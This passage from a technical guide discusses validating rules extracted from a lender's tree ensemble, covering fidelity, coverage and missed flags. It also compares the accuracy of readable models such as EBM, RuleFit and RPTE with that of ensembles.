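*Inspecting the disagreements.* The rules miss 54 of the applicants the ensemble flags. The validator can sort these applicants by each input variable, or fit a small tree that predicts whether the rules and the ensemble disagree. Suppose this reveals a cluster of applicants under 25 with less than a year in their jobs. A rule for this group would reproduce 28 of the missing flags and add seven that the ensemble did not make. That would raise class fidelity from 89.2% to 94.8% but overall fidelity by only 0.2 percentage points.

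The new rule may be the review's most important finding, because it raises the question of whether the lender treats young applicants fairly. The rule came from the second group of applicants, so the validator needs a third group to measure the fidelity of the extended set.

A validator who has some real outcomes can also measure accuracy where the rules and the ensemble agree, as *A Rule Extraction Technique Applied to Ensembles of Neural Networks, Random Forests* does. For flagged applicants, this shows how often a rejection that the rules account for was justified. But the lender may have few outcomes for applicants it rejected.

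The original 15 rules match 551 of the 10,000 test applicants, a coverage of 5.5%. Low coverage is expected because the rules describe only the flagged class. The default rule handles the other 9,449 applicants and agrees with the ensemble on 99.4% of them. This group includes all 54 missed flags, so the validation report should give that number and describe the applicants involved. It should also name groups with too few test cases to measure.

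Sometimes no rule set short enough for people to review meets the tolerances. The validator can then extract separate rules for different kinds of loans and divide the review among several people. Loosening the tolerances afterwards would make the summary look adequate without making it more faithful. It is better to report that a short rule set cannot summarise the ensemble to the required standard, since this is relevant to whether the lender should use the ensemble.

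### Training a readable model instead

The lender could avoid much of this work by training a readable model from the start, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Whether that would reduce accuracy depends on the task. Krishnamoorthy compared several models on the 12 mostly medical data sets. AUC, the measure of accuracy in the table, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

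| Model | Average AUC | Average conditions in the model |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 |
| LightGBM | 0.836 | 3,244 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 |
| RPTE | 0.830 | 72 |

RPTE, Krishnamoorthy's own method, grows a few small trees that share no variables and then fits all their weights together. It was not more accurate than XGBoost on any of the 12 data sets, but the median difference was only 0.006. An EBM adds up curves for single variables and pairs of variables, and it had the highest average accuracy. Its condition count makes it look less readable than it is, because people can read the curves as graphs. One data set with 178 variables also accounts for most of the EBM's average condition count, and the median is only about 500.

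Ten of the 12 data sets have fewer than 500 cases, so complex models have little chance to find patterns that simple ones miss. But on larger regression problems, extracted rules can be more accurate than simple models. In the intensive-care example, with about 21,000 admissions, ten rules extracted from the ensemble reached an R² of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for a single tree and 0.19 for a linear model. Over the 25 regression data sets in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, extracted rules were also more accurate than small models trained directly, at every size from five to 30 rules. So even a lender that wants a readable model may do well to train an ensemble first, then use the rules extracted from it instead of the ensemble.

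A separately trained, readable model gives a validator a useful benchmark, although it does not describe the existing ensemble. If the readable model predicts defaults about as well as the ensemble, the validator can ask why the lender needs the ensemble.

A tree similar in size to the rule set, trained only on real outcomes, also provides a test of the extraction, because the extracted rules should agree with the ensemble more often than that tree does. In Obregon's tests, however, such trees and RCProb's rules did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the ensembles, for either random forests or gradient boosting. The average benefit of extraction may therefore have been small. A validator can check whether it is larger for a particular ensemble by training one such tree and measuring its fidelity on the same applicants.
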